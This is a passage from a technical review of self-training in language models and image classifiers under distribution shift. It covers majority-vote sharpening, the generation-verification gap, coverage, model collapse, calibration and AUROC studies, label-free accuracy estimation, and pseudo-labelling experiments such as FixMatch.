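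He et al. prove that, under certain assumptions, the probability of the majority answer converges to one. If each update is run to completion, the total probability of all other answers is eventually multiplied by about $e^{-1/\beta}$ each round. Solutions that reach the majority answer keep their relative frequencies, and all other solutions disappear.

### When the sharpening theorem holds

The convergence to certainty depends on updating the reference model. He and colleagues first write the penalty with a single reference, but their derivation replaces it with the current model in every round. With a fixed reference and the same majority, every round has the same optimum. At $\beta=1$, a 40% majority would rise to 64% and stay there. But a fixed reference gives little protection if the penalty is weak. At $\beta=0.1$, the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, and the same answer rises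 to 99.99%.

Real training also takes small steps instead of reaching the optimum in each round. The theorem's main statement assumes only that the majority answer's probability keeps rising. That isn't enough, because a probability can rise forever and still level off at 70%. The proof uses a stronger condition, that every update covers at least a fixed share of the distance to the optimum.

The remaining assumption is that the majority answer never changes. He and colleagues checked this on four maths problems, taking 1,024 samples per vote. The leading answers started with between 7% and 15% of the samples and had over 98% after 50 steps, without ever losing the lead. Their usual training runs used only eight samples per vote, which makes each vote noisier. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one wrong answer 40%, and each round consists of a nine-sample vote and a full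 update at $\beta=1$, the first vote picks the wrong answer 27% of the time. Rewarding it cuts the right answer's probability to 36%, so the wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one. Over many rounds, this model becomes certain of the wrong answer about 23% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a wrong answer that starts at 60% loses to the right one 23% of the time. Smaller updates make such reversals rarer, because each vote changes the probabilities less.

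A shift towards harder questions can make votes closer and so break the theorem's assumption that the majority is stable. The theorem also treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one can change the majority on another. A shift does more damage when it makes the initial majority wrong, which the theorem's assumptions do not rule out.

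### When the model can judge its own answers

A model might judge answers in some other way than by counting them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how useful such judgements are with the generation-verification gap. This is the accuracy of the model's answers after weighting them by its own judgement, minus their accuracy before. Let $u$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $w$ be the weight that the model's judgement gives the answer. For one question, the gap is

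$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[wu]}{\mathbb{E}[w]}-\mathbb{E}[u]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

A confidence filter sets $w$ to 1 for answers that pass and 0 for the rest, so the gap is the filter's precision minus the model's accuracy. The gap is positive when correct answers tend to get higher weights and negative when wrong answers do. If the new model reproduces the weighted answers exactly, its accuracy changes by this gap.

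Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room for improvement. The table shows both for a filter that passes 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones:

| Accuracy before filtering | Precision after filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 2.9 points | 3% |
| 30% | 63% | 33 points | 47% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 points | 75% |

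When only 1% of answers are correct, even this fairly good filter keeps data that are 96% wrong, and eight samples have only an 8% chance of including a correct answer. Repetition could still help. If the filter kept passing correct answers at four times the rate of wrong ones, three more rounds would raise accuracy from 3.9% to 14%, then 39%, then 72%. A majority vote could not produce this improvement if the most common answer was wrong.

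Song and colleagues found that in practice the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, at a rate that did not depend on the model's size. For small models, including Llama-2 7B and two with half a billion parameters, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every way of asking the model to judge its answers, even though the models solved some of the problems.

A distribution shift can make the correlation between weights and correctness negative, and each round of filtering then lowers accuracy. Song and colleagues point out that even then, a developer could use a small labelled set to adjust the weights. In effect, the developer could learn from the labels to prefer answers the model rates lower.

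*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the slowdown with differential equations. It compares a model's single responses with the best of several responses, chosen by the model itself, and counts lower uncertainty as better. The equations assume that training improves both at a rate that depends on the gap between them. Single responses improve faster, so the gap closes and progress levels off exponentially. A larger initial gap leads to a better final result. The curves fit the measured uncertainty of real models well, but a model that grows confident in wrong answers could follow the same curve.

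### Coverage: whether sampling finds the answer

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, asked how many samples sharpening requires. They take the model's own probability for a whole response as its confidence, and call a model sharpened when it gives nearly all its probability to the response $y^*(x)$ that the original model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ rated most likely for prompt $x$. Such a response can be hard to find. Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most likely one among all possible responses can be computationally intractable. The coverage coefficient measures how rarely sampling produces it:

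$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

If the most likely response has a probability of 10% on every prompt, the coefficient is 10. If the probability is 10% on half the prompts and 0.1% on the rest, the coefficient is 505, mostly because of the prompts with the lower probability. Long responses can also make the coefficient large. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 95%, appears about once in 28,500 samples.

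Huang, Block and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any method that learns only by sampling responses and reading their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient. A simple filter comes close to that minimum by drawing many responses per prompt, keeping the most probable one and fine-tuning the model on the results. Accepting responses that are nearly the most likely reduces the number of samples needed. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid the dependence on coverage under further assumptions about the model.

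The coverage coefficient concerns the model's most likely response, which need not be correct. Suppose the most likely response is a wrong answer with a probability of 10%, and the right answer has a probability of 0.1%. Coverage is good and sharpening takes few samples, but sharpening moves the model's probability onto the wrong answer. If the right answer is the most likely response but has a probability of only 0.1%, sharpening would help, but finding that answer once takes about a thousand samples. A distribution shift can cause either problem, by making the most likely response wrong or by spreading the model's probability over more responses.

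Huang, Block and colleagues call it a "tacit assumption" that a model's most likely response is useful. They found some evidence for it on familiar tasks. The small model Phi-3.5-mini assigned noticeably higher probabilities to its correct solutions to MATH problems than to its wrong ones.

### Guarantees that allow some shift

Self-training can provably correct errors if the data have enough structure. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studies image classifiers that learn from pseudo-labels while also learning to give similar images the same label, as in FixMatch. If most images near a mislabelled one have correct labels, learning to label similar images alike can correct the wrong pseudo-label.

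For this to work, mislabelled images need enough correctly labelled neighbours. Wei and colleagues define two images as neighbours if small alterations, such as crops or slight changes to the pixels, can make them overlap. A class has expansion $c$ if, for any small enough set $V$ of its images, the neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}(V)$ is at least $c$ times as large as $V$ (or includes the whole class):

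$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V))\ge\min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of class $i$. They assume that fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in every class are wrong, that expansion exceeds 3 for sets up to the size of the largest share of errors in any class, and that only a small share of images, $\mu$, lie close to another class. The best classifier under their training objective then satisfies

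$$\text{new error}\le\frac{2}{c-1}\times\text{pseudo-label error}+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

where $c$ is now the smaller of the expansion and one divided by the highest error rate in any class. If 10% of the pseudo-labels in every class are wrong, expansion is 6 and $\mu$ is 0.5%, the bound is about 5%. If 25% are wrong, it is 18%, and at a third the guaranteed improvement disappears.

The theorem covers a classifier trained on one distribution and applied to another if its pseudo-labels on the new data meet these conditions. A shift breaks the guarantee if it pushes the error in even one class above a third, however accurate the classifier is overall. A shift can also create an isolated group of images, such as photographs taken at night, with few neighbours in the rest of the class. If the classifier mislabels the whole group, it has too few correctly labelled neighbours for the errors to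 be corrected. Wei and colleagues use no confidence filter in this analysis. They note that an earlier analysis of co-training, also based on expansion, required every confident pseudo-label to be correct.

If the data change gradually, a model can instead adapt in small steps. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) analyse this approach in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. Their classifier labels slightly shifted data, trains on those labels, and repeats this for each later stage of the shift. They consider two classes separated by a linear boundary and assume that no example moves further in one stage than the classifier's margin, which is the distance that training is meant to keep between the boundary and the data. An example that was well inside its class then remains on the correct side of the boundary, and retraining restores the margin. They also assume that the class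 proportions stay the same and that, at every stage, some linear classifier separates the classes well.

Without the intermediate data, self-training can fail completely. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which a classifier with no errors on the original data gets every example wrong after the data shifts in two stages, and self-training directly on the shifted data doesn't reduce the error. They also trained a classifier to recognise gender in school portraits from 1905 to 1935 and tested it on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later portraits raised accuracy from 75% to 77%, while self-training on the years in between, in order, raised it to 84%.

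Errors can still accumulate. The bound is on the classifier's loss, which is at least as large as its error rate. If each stage shifts the data by a share $s$ of the margin, the main term in the bound grows by a factor of $2/(1-s)$ per stage. For a shift of half the margin, the factor is 4, so a loss of 0.1% could grow to 26% in four stages. In another constructed example, the loss itself doubles every two stages until it reaches at least one half, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

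A sudden shift violates the assumption of small steps, and the change in disease rates in the hospital example would violate the assumption of constant class proportions. A shift that only mixes in more and more examples from the final distribution isn't gradual in the required sense, because each new example is still far from the old ones. Kumar and colleagues found that gradual self-training did not help in that case.

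### What repeated self-rewarding guarantees

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse repeated training of language models in which the reward for a response is the log-probability the model assigns to it. They conclude that repetition overcomes a poor starting model, but their theorem concerns the model's confidence in its most probable response, whether or not that response is correct.

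In a complete update with the same kind of penalty as before, the factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ becomes $\pi(y)^{1/\beta}$, so the new probability is proportional to $\pi(y)^{1+1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. Three responses at 40%, 30% and 30% move to 47%, 26% and 26%, and after two more rounds the first has 83%. Squaring never changes the order, so if the most likely response is wrong, it stays the most likely and its probability grows each round.

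Fu and colleagues count a prompt as a failure if the final model gives its own most likely response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. After $T$ rounds with $n$ training examples each, they show that the share of failures is at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\right)$$

Here $\kappa_0$ is the coverage coefficient of the starting model. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its top response on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between the log-probabilities of the top response and the runner-up. The analysis also assumes that the set of models available to training includes the ideal result of each update.

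The term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows, which is the basis for the claim about poor starting models. But $\kappa_0$ measures only how uncertain the starting model is, not its errors. Additional rounds can also at most halve the bound. Because $c$ covers every round including the start, $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, so the term that shrinks is never larger than the one that stays.

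On unfamiliar prompts, the model may give its top response a very low probability or barely prefer it to the runner-up. Either would make the bound too large to be useful. Even if the bound holds, it guarantees accuracy only if the top response is correct. A shift is more likely to break this assumption than any other.

### Whether filtering prevents collapse

Collapse during self-training can mean a loss of accuracy or a loss of diversity. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that errors grow exponentially when each generation of a model trains on the previous one's output, unless the training data include enough real examples. They also prove that having each model filter its output by internal confidence can by itself prevent collapse, even when all the training data are synthetic.

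Any such guarantee of real accuracy requires confidence to be related to quality. In the confident-errors case from the previous section, the filter keeps 210 wrong answers and 150 correct ones in its first round, and further training can reinforce the wrong ones. Distribution shift breaks the guarantee by weakening or reversing the relation between confidence and quality.

Selection can also cause collapse. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, study a simple model that fits a bell curve to data, generates new data from the curve, and fits again. If new data replace the old each round, random sampling errors accumulate and the curve's variance shrinks to zero. Keeping all the earlier data prevents this, and with 100 samples per round the expected variance settles at about 98% of its original value.

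Qiao and colleagues then add a filter that keeps a fixed fraction of each new batch, choosing the samples closest to a target. They prove that the variance now goes to zero even if all the earlier data remain, and that the average moves to the target. The variance falls as a power law, quickly at first and then slowly. Their proof assumes that the model starts close enough to the target for the filter to keep pulling it closer.

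Their filter compares samples with a small local dataset, such as one hospital's records, but they note that the same mathematics covers other ways of choosing the best of several outputs. A filter based on the model's own probability has a similar effect in this simple setting. Suppose it keeps the most probable half of the samples, which are those nearest the average. With unlimited samples, if new data replace the old, the variance falls to 14% of its original value after one round and 0.3% after three. If equal batches accumulate instead, it falls to 14% after ten rounds and 2% after a hundred.

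The two results are compatible because a filter can stop errors from growing without preserving variety. For a maths problem with one right answer, concentrating on that answer is harmless. But when the data should cover many kinds of case, a filter can remove valid examples because they are unusual. In Qiao and colleagues' analysis, this loss of variety comes from a distribution shift between the filter's reference data and the wider population. For example, a hospital that treats few children might reject realistic synthetic records of children because they differ from its own patients' records, and after several rounds the model would rarely generate any. As a partial remedy, Qiao and colleagues had several institutions build a shared reference without exchanging their raw data, which reduced the loss of diversity in their experiments.

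## Measurements of confidence on unfamiliar tasks

All these guarantees depend on how confidence relates to correctness on the new data. Researchers can measure this by collecting a model's answers and confidence scores on an unfamiliar task, without further training, and comparing them with an answer key. This test shows how good a filter's first selection would be, but not what happens once the model trains on that selection, because training changes both the answers and the scores.

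In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested image classifiers on photographs with increasing blur, noise and other corruption. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the corruption increased. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that rescaling confidence after training works poorly under distribution shift. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues asked language models for the probability that their own answers were true. In sufficiently large models, these self-evaluations correlated with accuracy, as *Certainty robustness* (2026) notes. Kadavath's team also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer. These predictions were still somewhat useful on new kinds of questions, but they were poorly calibrated.

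### Overconfidence on hard questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 after registering their analysis plan. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%. The excess confidence came from hard tasks, such as logic questions from a law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where the models did well, all but the smallest were underconfident.

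Michael and colleagues varied the difficulty of a question without changing its type. They gave each model a person's sex and minimum age and asked it to guess the age at death and state the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculated the real probability from US life tables. Average confidence was 34.2% for the one-year range, which was the hardest, but the real probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, average confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. Their simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder or easier.

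AUROC was not reported. The nearest measure is the correlation between stated confidence and the real probability in the age-at-death test. It averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) and 0.48 for the other six. The two groups guessed about equally well, so the difference was in their confidence. Claude Haiku 3, one of the six, barely lowered its confidence as the questions got harder.

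Average confidence falls as questions get harder, but more slowly than accuracy does. An absolute threshold therefore admits too many wrong answers to hard questions and rejects too many correct answers to easy ones. A top-fraction rule works better on a mix of hard and easy questions because average confidence is still lower on the hard ones.

### New languages and new kinds of question

Translating a question affects confidence much less than asking about unfamiliar facts. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,650 trivia, maths and logic questions in English and in Marathi, a language of western India. Each model answered each question and then stated the probability that its answer was correct. Translation changed the expected calibration error (ECE) by between −0.016 and +0.045, depending on the model and subject.

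Native speakers then wrote 201 questions about local events from Marathi news reports. The table compares these with the English trivia questions:

| Model | ECE, English trivia | ECE, local questions | AUROC, English trivia | AUROC, local questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.194 | 0.287 | 0.606 | 0.579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.077 | 0.255 | 0.703 | 0.616 |

Calibration clearly got worse for both models. Discrimination also fell, but the drop for GPT-5.4 is smaller than the margin of error on its English score. Kale warns that the local questions differ from the others in more ways than locality, so local knowledge may not be the only cause.

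The same tests show that calibration can be a poor guide to how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.4 was worse calibrated on English logic puzzles than on English trivia (ECE of 0.286 against 0.194), but its confidence separated right from wrong answers better on the puzzles (AUROC of 0.690 against 0.606). Two annotators sorted 200 wrong answers by type of error. Answers containing invented facts had the highest average confidence, at 76%, so they are the errors most likely to pass a confidence filter.

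Developers can recalibrate a confidence score for new data without labels if they treat agreement between answers as a substitute for correctness. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) proposes one such method, BASC. It samples two answers to each unlabelled question, records whether they match, and fits a rule that converts the confidence score of a single answer into the probability that a second answer would agree with it. In the fuller version, a small model first learns a better score from the language model's internal state.

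Let $C$ be the resulting confidence, let $Z$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $S$ be the probability that another sample gives the same answer. The calibration error at a given confidence then satisfies

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[Z\mid C]-C\big|\le\big|\mathbb{E}[S\mid C]-C\big|+\big|\mathbb{E}[Z-S\mid C]\big|$$

Unlabelled data can reduce the first term on the right. The second term measures how far agreement differs from correctness, and it is large for a model that repeats the same mistakes.

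Zollo and colleagues fitted BASC on one set of questions and tested it on another, using up to nine reasoning models. These are the average calibration errors:

| Change between fitting and testing | Raw token probability | BASC, recalibration only | BASC, fuller version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different languages, same maths set | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Different maths sets | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
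| Different question-answering sets | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |

The fuller version's error was 0.046 on maths and 0.119 on question answering when the fitting and test questions came from the same set. Switching datasets doubled its error on maths and raised it by about a third on question answering. When the switch was from one maths set to another, recalibration alone was worse than no recalibration, because the rule fitted on one set did not hold on the other.

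The shift results don't include AUROC. Without a shift, recalibration cut the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069 but barely changed their AUROC, which went from 0.655 to 0.647. The fitted rule never reverses the order of two answers, so it can help an absolute threshold but not a top-fraction filter. Agreement among 100 samples ranked answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.836, but takes far more compute. The shift in these tests is between the data used for fitting and the data used for testing. The models may have seen similar questions in training, since all five datasets are public and widely used.

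In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models write programs and then judge whether each program was correct. They ran tests to determine which programs were actually correct. The confidence score was the model's probability of answering "Yes". For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the score's AUROC was 0.759 when the programming language stayed the same and 0.755 when it changed. The AUROC of a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal state, fell from 0.878 to 0.790.

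The stability of confidence here is unsurprising, because its two averages cover the same three languages with almost the same score. The confidence score had only a temperature setting to fit, whereas the probe learned from labelled programs in one language. The AUROC of confidence did change with the task, from 0.815 on algorithmic puzzles to 0.650 on practical tasks that use software libraries. Campos and colleagues measured discrimination but not calibration.

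Much of this discrimination comes from telling easy problems from hard ones. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, AUROC after a change of language was between 0.58 and 0.64 for every method and both models. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested how high AUROC can be when confidence reflects only difficulty. They simulated 100,000 questions of evenly varying difficulty, with ten answers each, and set the confidence of every answer to the probability of answering that question correctly. This score had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83 across all answers, but its AUROC among answers to the same question is exactly 0.5, because they all get the same score.

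Filtering by a confidence score that tracks only question difficulty improves the precision of the kept data by selecting easy questions, but it can't distinguish a right solution from a wrong one to the same problem. If a distribution shift leaves only questions of similar difficulty, the filter loses most of its value, even if its AUROC on the original mixture was high.

### What post-training does to calibration and discrimination

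Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into one that follows instructions or solves problems. Base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), but instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback harm calibration even when they improve accuracy. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed the open Tülu 3 models through post-training and found that their probabilities became sharper at every stage. A fixed confidence threshold would therefore tend to pass more answers after each stage.

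Even ordinary training on correct labels can have this effect if it goes on long enough. Xie and colleagues trained image classifiers and fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B on science questions. Calibration error reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. One image classifier was still unsure about some images after 60 passes through the data. By the end of training, its confidence in them was close to its confidence in the images it had been sure about from the start. They measured this on familiar data, so distribution shift was not the cause.

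Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, measured calibration and discrimination on subjects outside the training data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model on maths problems, then tested them on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and the much harder SimpleQA). One version of each model received a reward only for correct answers. In another version, which they call CALIBER, the model also states its confidence before and after reasoning. Its first estimate earns a reward for matching the model's success rate over several attempts at the problem, and its second for matching whether the answer it has just given is correct. The scores below are for confidence stated after answering:

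| Model and test | ECE before | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC before | AUROC, correctness reward | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GPQA | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.503 | 0.585 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.674 | 0.809 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.627 | 0.669 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.503 | 0.731 |
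| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.111 | 0.597 | 0.509 | 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.399 | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.673 |

Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy in five of the six tests, but it also raised calibration error in all six and lowered AUROC in five. In four of those five, AUROC fell to about chance, so the model's stated confidence became almost useless for choosing among its answers. CALIBER reduced calibration error in every test and raised AUROC in most, although the smaller model's AUROC on GPQA stayed at its starting level.

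Finlay and colleagues also trained a version of the 30-billion-parameter model that stated its confidence only before reasoning. On maths problems like those in its training data, its ECE was 0.023, almost as good as CALIBER's 0.022, but its AUROC was only 0.508. It gave nearly every answer the same confidence, like the flat score in the earlier six-answer example.

How useful a given AUROC is also depends on accuracy. After CALIBER training, the 30-billion-parameter model answered 57% of TriviaQA questions correctly and 5% of SimpleQA questions. Suppose its confidence scores for correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, spaced to give the measured AUROC. If only the most confident tenth of its answers were kept, about 97% of those would be correct on TriviaQA and about 12% on SimpleQA.

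Rewards for accurate confidence don't always improve discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning with such rewards improved ECE but lowered AUROC as training went on. The models stated only a few different confidence values, so training had little variation to learn from. Fine-tuning them beforehand to use more values improved both measures. Similarly, Finlay and colleagues found that the confidence estimates their model gave before reasoning collapsed to a handful of values unless a warm-up stage trained those estimates first.

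Other experiments start from one model and compare types of post-training. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems. One learned by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. Another learned by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a larger model. The last learned by on-policy distillation, in which the larger model gives feedback on each token of the smaller model's own solutions. Li and colleagues then compared a plain majority vote with a vote among only the most confident 10% of solutions, where confidence was an average over the tokens of each solution:

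| Type of post-training | Accuracy, plain vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The same filter helped one model and hurt two others. The distilled model became more confident in wrong solutions than in correct ones later in the reasoning. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from two competitions with only 30 problems each, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

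By one measure, the model trained by reinforcement learning also tended to be more confident on problems it got wrong. Li and colleagues measured how concentrated each model's predictions were just before it began a solution and tested whether this predicted a correct majority vote. For this model, the AUROC averaged 0.320 and was below 0.5 on all four maths sets, so selecting the problems with the highest scores would have favoured the ones it got wrong. The model ranked finished solutions better than it predicted which problems it could solve, so a developer who filters problems before generating solutions can't rely on a test of confidence in finished answers.

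*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct and found better results with supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on correct answers, some of them the model's own, gave an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879 over seven tasks, while reinforcement learning left the ECE at 0.135. However, the models were tested on the same tasks they had trained on, and the fine-tuning also included examples of self-evaluation. Together with the results of Li and colleagues, these findings suggest that the type of training method is a poor predictor of how well the resulting model ranks its answers. A developer needs to measure discrimination on the exact model that will do the selecting, with the same confidence score and on the new data.

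### Estimating accuracy without labels

Without labels for the new data, a developer can try to estimate accuracy from the model's scores. The simplest estimate is average confidence, which equals accuracy if the model is calibrated on the new data but can be far off if it isn't. On SimpleQA, the larger model that Finlay and colleagues trained only for correctness was right about 5% of the time, while its ECE of 0.942 implies an average confidence of about 99%.

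Average thresholded confidence, or ATC, is less sensitive to inflated scores. Garg and colleagues start with labelled data from the old distribution and choose a threshold $t$ so that the share of answers with a score $s(x)$ below $t$ equals the model's error rate:

$$P_{\text{old}}\big(s(x)<t\big)=\text{error}_{\text{old}}$$

The threshold $t$ is the confidence score at which the share of old answers scoring below it equals the model's error rate on the old questions. The estimated error on the new data is the share of new answers that score below $t$, $P_{\text{new}}(s(x)<t)$. The score $s(x)$ can be the top probability or the negative entropy. For example, if a model gets 20% of the old questions wrong and 20% of its answers to them score below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 45% of its answers to new questions score below 0.7, its estimated accuracy on them is 55%.

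ATC's accuracy estimate is exact whenever the number of wrong answers above the threshold equals the number of correct answers below it, because the two kinds of mistake cancel out. Suppose a model answers 1,000 new questions and gets 300 right, with 60 of the correct answers below the threshold. If 60 wrong answers are above it, then 300 answers in total are above it, and ATC correctly estimates an accuracy of 30%. If the model is confident in its errors and 350 wrong answers are above the threshold, the total above it rises to 590. The estimate is then 59%, almost twice the true accuracy.

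Garg and colleagues found that a threshold chosen on the old data worked well with modern networks in a wide range of settings, but ATC failed badly in some later tests. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), its average error ranged from 2.9 to 35.6 percentage points across several classification tasks and types of shift. In the worst case, using a separate threshold for each class reduced the error only to about 27 points. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) explains that a radar detector may assign high confidence to the wrong class when the echoes differ from those in its training data. This makes average confidence too optimistic and can also bias ATC.

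Different estimators fail under different shifts because each relies on its own assumption about what has stayed the same. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes a method that compares the model's confidence on the new data with the class proportions in the old data, and assumes that these proportions have not changed much. That assumption would be false in the hospital example, where the share of sick patients falls from 50% to 5%.

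Agreement between separately trained models offers another estimate. In 2022 Christina Baek and colleagues reported a pattern they called agreement-on-the-line. When they plotted how often pairs of neural networks agreed on old data against how often the same pairs agreed on new data, the points often lay close to a straight line. Where this happened, the accuracy of the individual networks followed nearly the same line. A developer can therefore find the line from agreement, which needs no labels, and use it to convert accuracy on the old data into an estimate for the new data. Suppose that one pair agrees on 90% of the old data and 70% of the new, while another agrees on 80% and 50%. On the line through these two points, a network with 85% accuracy on the old data should have 60% on the new. (The actual method rescales the percentages before fitting the line.)

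This works only if the models are different enough, which is hard to achieve with large pretrained models because versions fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested several ways of making the fine-tuned versions differ. Of these, only giving each version's final layer a different random starting point reliably produced the pattern. Combining models with different pretraining data also worked in some cases. With a suitable set of models, the estimates were highly precise on both image and language tasks.

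Knowing a model's exact accuracy is not enough to determine the precision of a confidence filter. If a model answers 300 of 1,000 new questions correctly and 260 of its answers pass the filter, those 260 could all be correct or all be wrong.

Self-training would also make the estimates unreliable. ATC's threshold is set for one model's scores, and training on confident answers usually raises those scores. In the example with 410 answers below the threshold, suppose that a round of training raises the scores of half of them above it without changing any answer. The estimated accuracy would rise from 59% to about 80%, while the true accuracy stayed at 30%. To keep the estimate meaningful, the developer would have to choose a new threshold after every round, using labelled questions the model had not trained on.

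## Experiments with image classifiers under distribution shift

Image classifiers have the longest record of training on their own confident predictions. Early experiments usually involved no distribution shift. Researchers took a fully labelled set of photographs, hid most of the labels, and had the model predict them. Later experiments used unlabelled images from other classes, hospitals or years, and the results were much less consistent.

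### When labelled and unlabelled images match

Sohn and colleagues used FixMatch to train a network on CIFAR-10 with labels for only 250 photographs, 25 in each of ten classes. Its error was about 5%, compared with about 40% for the same network trained on the labelled photographs alone. The labelled and unlabelled photographs came from the same collection, so what the network learned from labelled cats also applied to unlabelled ones.

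The threshold accounted for only about 1.6 points of this gain. At the end of one run with the usual threshold of 0.95, 98.1% of the unlabelled photographs passed, and 3.5% of those had wrong labels. With a threshold of 0.25, every photograph passed and 6.4% had wrong labels. Heavily distorting the images mattered far more. When Sohn and colleagues trained on lightly altered copies instead, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

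Accuracy also depended on which photographs were labelled. With one labelled photograph per class, median accuracy was 78% when the photographs were highly typical of their classes and 10% when they were outliers. Distribution shift can cause a similar problem by making the labelled images less representative of the unlabelled ones.

### Confirmation bias

Even without a shift, a model can learn its own mistakes and become more confident in them. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call this confirmation bias in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. They trained on all the unlabelled photographs, with no confidence threshold, and found that the model's confidence in its wrong predictions rose dramatically during training.

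They tried two remedies. One was mixup, which blends two images and blends their labels in the same proportion, such as 70% cat and 30% truck. This discourages extreme confidence. The other was to put at least 16 labelled photographs in every batch of 100. With only 500 labels in total, random selection would have supplied about one. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10:

| Training | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
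|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels only | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| With 16 labelled photographs per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

The remedies worked better in some networks than in others. With 500 labels, a second network still had an error of 29.5% after both remedies were applied. The error fell to 10.9% only when Arazo and colleagues also altered the colours of the images and randomly switched off parts of the network during training.

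Adding labelled photographs to each batch helps less under a shift, because the photographs come from the old distribution and can correct only the mistakes that the model also makes on that distribution.

### Unlabelled images from new classes, hospitals and years

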